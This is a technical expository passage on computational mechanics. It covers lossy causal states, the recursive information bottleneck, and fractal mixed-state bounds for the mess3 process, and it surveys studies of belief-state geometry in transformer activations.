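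The computation is also difficult. The 2014 preprint divides it into three tasks. Inferring the ε-machine is very likely NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Calculating how often each forward-time state occurs with each reverse-time state typically takes time and storage that grow exponentially with the number of causal states. Compressing the result is known to be NP-hard. These are worst-case results, and the paper's examples are small enough to solve. Marzen and Crutchfield add that working with blocks does not remove the difficulty, because it amounts to assuming a model whose memory is no longer than the block.

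Even when all three tasks succeed, the features summarize the past and may not work as a model that runs by itself. In the four-symbol cycle, for example, suppose one feature covers the two positions where the next symbol is 0, and the other covers the two where it is 1. After the first feature and a 0, the symbol after that could be 0 or 1, so the old feature and the new symbol do not determine the new feature. An observer would have to look at the past again to find it.

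The pairing in the 2010 paper avoids this problem because its two features alternate. But each gives 0 and 1 equal probability for the next symbol, so a machine that moves between them produces fair coin tosses. Although one feature correctly forecasts that the next two symbols will be 00 or 11, running the machine for two steps produces 01 and 10 just as often.

Still had already proposed a way to build the update into the compression. Her recursive information bottleneck, described in *Information Bottleneck Approach to Predictive Inference* (2014), chooses a rule Pr(new state | old state, new symbol). It maximises the information that the new state carries about the future, minus a penalty proportional to

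I[new state; old state and new symbol].

The procedure first compresses pasts of one symbol with the ordinary bottleneck. It runs the resulting model on the data and records which futures follow each combination of state and symbol. It then compresses those combinations to get a better update rule, and repeats these steps. The model can carry information from far back without a table of long pasts, because each state summarises what came before. The user also no longer has to decide how to divide a limited block length between past and future, a choice that can change the model OCF finds.

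As the penalty on memory goes to zero and the futures become infinitely long, the recursive method recovers the ε-machine. Still's argument is by induction. If the old state is a causal state, then it and the new symbol give the same forecast as the entire past. Grouping pairs of state and symbol that give equal forecasts therefore produces the next causal state. Since ε-machines are unifilar, the update involves no randomness.

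This guarantee, like the one for OCF, applies only when there is no penalty on memory. With a penalty, each update can discard information that a later update needs, and Still does not show that the resulting machine is the best one of its size. The method also needs long futures, because it can take many observations to tell which state a process such as the Even Process was in. Marzen and Crutchfield suggested removing this need by rewriting the recursive objective in terms of forward-time and reverse-time states, but left this for later work.

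## Infinitely many causal states, and what trained networks represent

The 2016 method starts from a list of causal states, but most processes have infinitely many. In their 2017 paper, Marzen and Crutchfield study processes of this kind that a small hidden Markov model can still generate. The causal states of these processes are often uncountable.

### From three hidden states to a fractal

One of their examples, mess3, has three hidden states, A, B and C, and three symbols, 0, 1 and 2. At each step the model stays in its state with probability 1 − 2x or moves to each of the other two with probability x. The resulting state then produces its own symbol (0 for A, 1 for B, 2 for C) with probability α, and each of the other symbols with probability (1 − α)/2. Here x = 0.15 and α = 0.6.

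Every state can produce every symbol, so an observer never learns the state for certain. At best, the observer can track a mixed state, which is the set of probabilities of A, B and C given the symbols so far. The observer updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after each new symbol. If they start at one third each, they become (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) after a 0. A second 0 changes them to (0.73, 0.13, 0.13), while a 1 instead gives (0.32, 0.51, 0.17).

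In mess3, different mixed states always give different probabilities for the next symbol, so no two belong to the same causal state. An infinite past can be any endless sequence of 0s, 1s and 2s, so there are uncountably many pasts, and they lead to uncountably many mixed states. In the Even Process, by contrast, only two mixed states recur, one for each causal state.

Three probabilities that add up to one can be drawn as a point in a triangle. For mess3 these points form a fractal. The last symbol places the point in one of three shrunken, distorted copies of the whole figure, the last two symbols place it in one of nine smaller copies, and so on. The copies may overlap.

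The excess entropy is at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, because past and future can share no more information than the hidden state holds. But the statistical complexity is infinite, so no finite memory predicts mess3 perfectly. The remaining question is how fast the memory must grow as the distortion d shrinks.

### Keeping only the box

Marzen and Crutchfield divide the space of mixed states into boxes of side ε and remember only which box the current mixed state is in. Two fractal dimensions determine how the memory required grows as ε shrinks. The number of occupied boxes grows roughly as (1/ε)^dim₀, where dim₀ is the box-counting dimension, which is 1 for a line and 2 for a filled area. The entropy of the boxes grows as dim₁ · log(1/ε), where dim₁ is the information dimension, which accounts for how often the process visits each box and cannot exceed dim₀.

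Mixed states in the same box give similar forecasts, so d shrinks at least about as fast as ε. This leads to the paper's two upper bounds:

number of features ≲ (1/d)^dim₀

entropy of the features ≲ dim₁ · log(1/d).

Marzen and Crutchfield estimate by counting occupied boxes that dim₀ is about 1.8 for mess3. Cutting d tenfold then allows up to about 63 times as many features (10^1.8) and up to 6 more bits of entropy. With x = 0.05, the dimension is about 1.9 and the factor for features is about 79. The past determines the box, so the entropy of the boxes is also their code rate.

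The familiar alternative is to store the last L symbols. If the number of possible pasts grows as e^(h₀L) and the distortion d falls as e^(−λL), the number of features grows as (1/d)^(h₀/λ). This exponent can be large even for a process with two causal states. Take the Even Process, altered so that state A produces a 1 nine times in ten. With boxes, two features are enough to predict it perfectly. With stored symbols, cutting d tenfold requires about 44 more symbols, which multiplies the number of possible pasts by more than a billion.

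For a process with uncountably many causal states, the paper uses the smaller of two exponents, h₀/λ and dim₀. Each comes from a particular way of building features. The paper proves no matching lower bound, so the best features could need much less memory.

### A shorter proof and a smaller exponent

The proof that d shrinks with ε has a weak step. Marzen and Crutchfield first bound the distortion for the next L symbols, and their bound contains a term proportional to εL. The future is infinitely long, so they need to let ε shrink before L grows. They defend this change of order with what they call a "plausibility argument".

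A different argument, which is not in the paper, avoids the problem. Let y be a mixed state in a box, and let m be the average of all the mixed states there, weighted by how often they occur. The forecast attached to the box is the forecast from m. Running the same model from two distributions over its hidden states cannot increase the divergence between them, however far ahead one looks. So d is at most the average of D(y‖m), and in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits)

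D(y‖m) ≤ Σ (yᵢ − mᵢ)² / mᵢ,

where i runs over the hidden states. Within a box, yᵢ and mᵢ differ by at most ε. Their average difference is also at most 2mᵢ, because yᵢ is never negative and has mean mᵢ. Each hidden state therefore adds at most 2ε to the average, and

d ≤ 2|G|ε nats

for a model with |G| hidden states. This covers the whole future at once.

The bound improves if the mixed states stay away from the edges of the triangle, where some hidden state has probability zero. If every mᵢ is at least c, each term in the sum is at most ε²/c, so d ≤ |G|ε²/c. In mess3, with the values above, every hidden state has probability at least 1/16 once the observer has seen a symbol. This gives d ≤ 48ε², which is tighter than 6ε for boxes narrower than 1/8.

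Cutting d tenfold now requires boxes only √10 times narrower. That halves both exponents, so the number of features grows by a factor of about 8 instead of 63. For mess3, the published exponent is at least twice as large as necessary. In the comparison with stored symbols, h₀/λ should therefore be set against an exponent of about 0.9 rather than 1.8.

### One test on data

The bounds also limit how many states a given amount of data can justify. With T symbols, the estimate of d has an error of about 1/√T, so a smaller reduction in d from adding states can't be distinguished from noise. Substituting this error for d in the bounds gives a maximum of about T^(dim₀/2) states.

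Marzen and Crutchfield ran one test, on the simple nondeterministic source with its two symbols swapped. They used Bayesian inference to weigh candidate ε-machines against data of increasing length T. The average size of the inferred machine grew in proportion to log T, as they had predicted for this source.

The result provides little evidence about the fractal bounds. This source has countably infinitely many causal states, and its distortion falls exponentially with the number of states, so the prediction came from a separate argument. The search also included only machines of a type known to suit the source. Nobody ran the same test on mess3, where the bound is a power of T.

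Wieck-Sosa and Shalizi derive learning rates for neural-network estimators, and these rates improve when the space of predictive states has fewer dimensions. Their theory requires a space that finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities can describe. The triangle around mess3's fractal meets this condition but the fractal itself does not, so the theory can't give a better rate for the fractal's 1.8 dimensions than for the triangle's 2.

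### The fractal inside a transformer

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, reads a sequence of symbols and predicts the next one. Its layers compute a list of numbers, called activations, at each position. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer on sequences from mess3, then used linear regression to find the two-dimensional projection of its 64 activations that best matched the correct mixed states. The projected points formed mess3's fractal.

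The fractal emerged gradually during training. It also appeared in held-out data when the regression used only 20% of the inputs. When the researchers shuffled the mixed states among the inputs, the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so regression alone could not have produced the shape.

In Mess3, the next-symbol probabilities determine the mixed state, so the process cannot be used to test whether the network represents more than its next prediction. Shai and colleagues tested this with the random-random XOR process, in which many of the 36 mixed states share the same next-symbol probabilities. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between mixed states closely (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and distances between next-symbol probabilities poorly (0.31). The match required combining activations from all the layers, because the last layer had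 lost some of the distinctions between mixed states that don't help predict the next symbol.

Later work explains how a transformer produces this fractal. Bayes' rule updates beliefs one symbol at a time, but attention, the component that collects information from earlier positions, processes the symbols in parallel. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) found that attention in a one-layer transformer adds a separate correction for each earlier symbol. In mess3, the weight of a correction is multiplied by 1 − 3x, or 0.55, with each step back. The sum of the corrections forms a different fractal, which the layer after attention turns into the correct one.

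These networks were small and had been trained only on the process in question. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six existing open-weight language models prompts of 20,000 symbols from 40 hidden Markov models. Regression recovered the mixed states with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. When the researchers replaced the represented mixed state with another, the output moved towards the forecast that the new state implies.

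Their controls make the high R² values less impressive. Even when the prompt consisted of independent random symbols, the activations often allowed a good reconstruction of the mixed state that the last few symbols would imply. Some of the fit may therefore come from the activations storing recent symbols. In two of the four families of processes, though, the activations held information about the mixed state that next-symbol probabilities could not explain.

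### How far networks fall short

A model may not predict accurately even when the mixed states can be found in its activations. Balcells and colleagues compared the models' output with predictors that use only the last k symbols. For Qwen3.5-9B, the median k that matched the model's performance was between 3.4 and 4.7, depending on the process family. For most combinations of model and process, a readout trained on intermediate activations predicted better than the model's output, so some usable information in the activations did not reach the output.

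Marzen, Riechers and Crutchfield had already measured the shortfall for recurrent networks, which update an internal state with each symbol, in *Complexity-calibrated Benchmarks for Machine Learning Reveal When Next-Generation Reservoir Computer Predictions Succeed* (2023). They generated data from 100 random ε-machines, for which they could calculate the lowest possible error rate. This minimum is typically about one symbol in four for large machines of this kind. The best networks, long short-term memory networks with 110 nodes, still made roughly 50% more errors than the minimum.

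A lack of storage does not explain the result, since recording which of a machine's roughly 240 causal states it is in takes less than 8 bits. One of the weaker predictors stored the last ten binary symbols, which can take up to 10 bits, but much of that information was useless for prediction. The benchmark did not include transformers, so its 50% figure does not apply to current language models.

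### Training without a price on memory

The code rate includes all the information the activations retain about the past, whereas regression detects only the part that matches the mixed state, so a clean fractal is not evidence that a network has compressed the past. Without noise or rounding, a network that gives every past different activations has discarded nothing. Having few dimensions doesn't show compression either, since a single number of unlimited precision can hold a whole sequence in its digits. In mess3, even a perfect copy of the fractal would have an infinite code rate. To measure the rate, one would have to specify the precision or noise of the activations and calculate how much information about the past survives.

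Ordinary next-token training rewards accurate prediction and does not penalize memory, like the bottleneck objective with 1/β set to zero. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, point out that a transformer is under particularly little pressure to compress, because attention can look up earlier tokens. So the activations at one position need not contain everything relevant to the future.

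Teoh and colleagues add a second training goal, which is to predict the final activations at the next position from the next token and the final activations at the current position. They prove that if a network meets both goals perfectly, these activations are sufficient for predicting the whole future. Wieck-Sosa and Shalizi prove a similar result for any state that predicts one step ahead and can be updated from itself and the next symbol. Neither theorem limits memory, because a state that stores the entire past meets both conditions.

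Training may still favour compact representations. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five independent processes into a single stream with 432 different symbols. Tracking every combination of hidden states would take 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately takes 10. About 10 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the trained transformer's activations. When the researchers made the processes depend on one another, the network still tracked them separately at first, which made its predictions less accurate, and added dimensions later. This trades accuracy for a smaller representation, but size here is measured in dimensions, and nobody set how much accuracy to give up for each dimension saved.

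Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, imposed a limit directly by adding a bottleneck layer to a recurrent network that predicted chaotic systems. The network could then predict systems it had not been trained on, whereas without the layer it fitted only its training data. Compression may not explain the difference. The recurrent connections were fixed, so removing the bottleneck also removed the only layer trained by backpropagation. The best bottleneck was also as wide as the ten-dimensional input.

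### What a limited predictor keeps

When capacity runs out, the training objective affects which features a network keeps. In *Predictive Closure*, Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026) studied joint-embedding predictive architectures, which learn to predict their own representation of the next observation instead of the observation itself. They prove that under ideal training, out of all the feature sets that fit its capacity, such a system keeps the one whose current values carry the most information about the set's next values.

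A system that represents a waiting cyclist may also benefit from representing the colour of a traffic light that changes at random. The light's next colour is unpredictable, but its current colour helps predict whether the cyclist will move. In experiments with simple image sequences, Levy and colleagues found that an unpredictable feature became easier to recover from the representation as it became more useful for predicting other features. Strengthening the links within one group of features could also displace a competing group from the representation, even though the competing group had not changed.

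This objective differs from the one used to find lossy causal states, which rewards information about the future of the data. A system that predicts its own representation can score well by keeping a fixed background pattern and discarding everything that moves. The features it keeps therefore do not show which features a bottleneck on the data would keep.

The memory a predictor needs also depends on what it observes. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on the behaviour of two interacting agents. When both agents were visible, the correct mixed states fit in 8 dimensions, split into one group for each agent. When either agent was hidden, the mixed states needed about 22 dimensions, because the observer could no longer track the two agents separately. The networks also used more dimensions when an agent was hidden, 27 on average compared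 with 16. Ehrlich and colleagues caution that such counts can miss features that share directions in the activations.

Restricting what can happen has the opposite effect. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) describes an environment with a hidden bit that an agent can either hold fixed or reset at random. The agent sees only noisy readings of the bit. If it may hold the bit for any length of time, the readings can lead to infinitely many mixed states, each with its own forecast. If the agent always resets the bit after one or two holds, only finitely many mixed states occur, and the combined process has a finite ε-machine.
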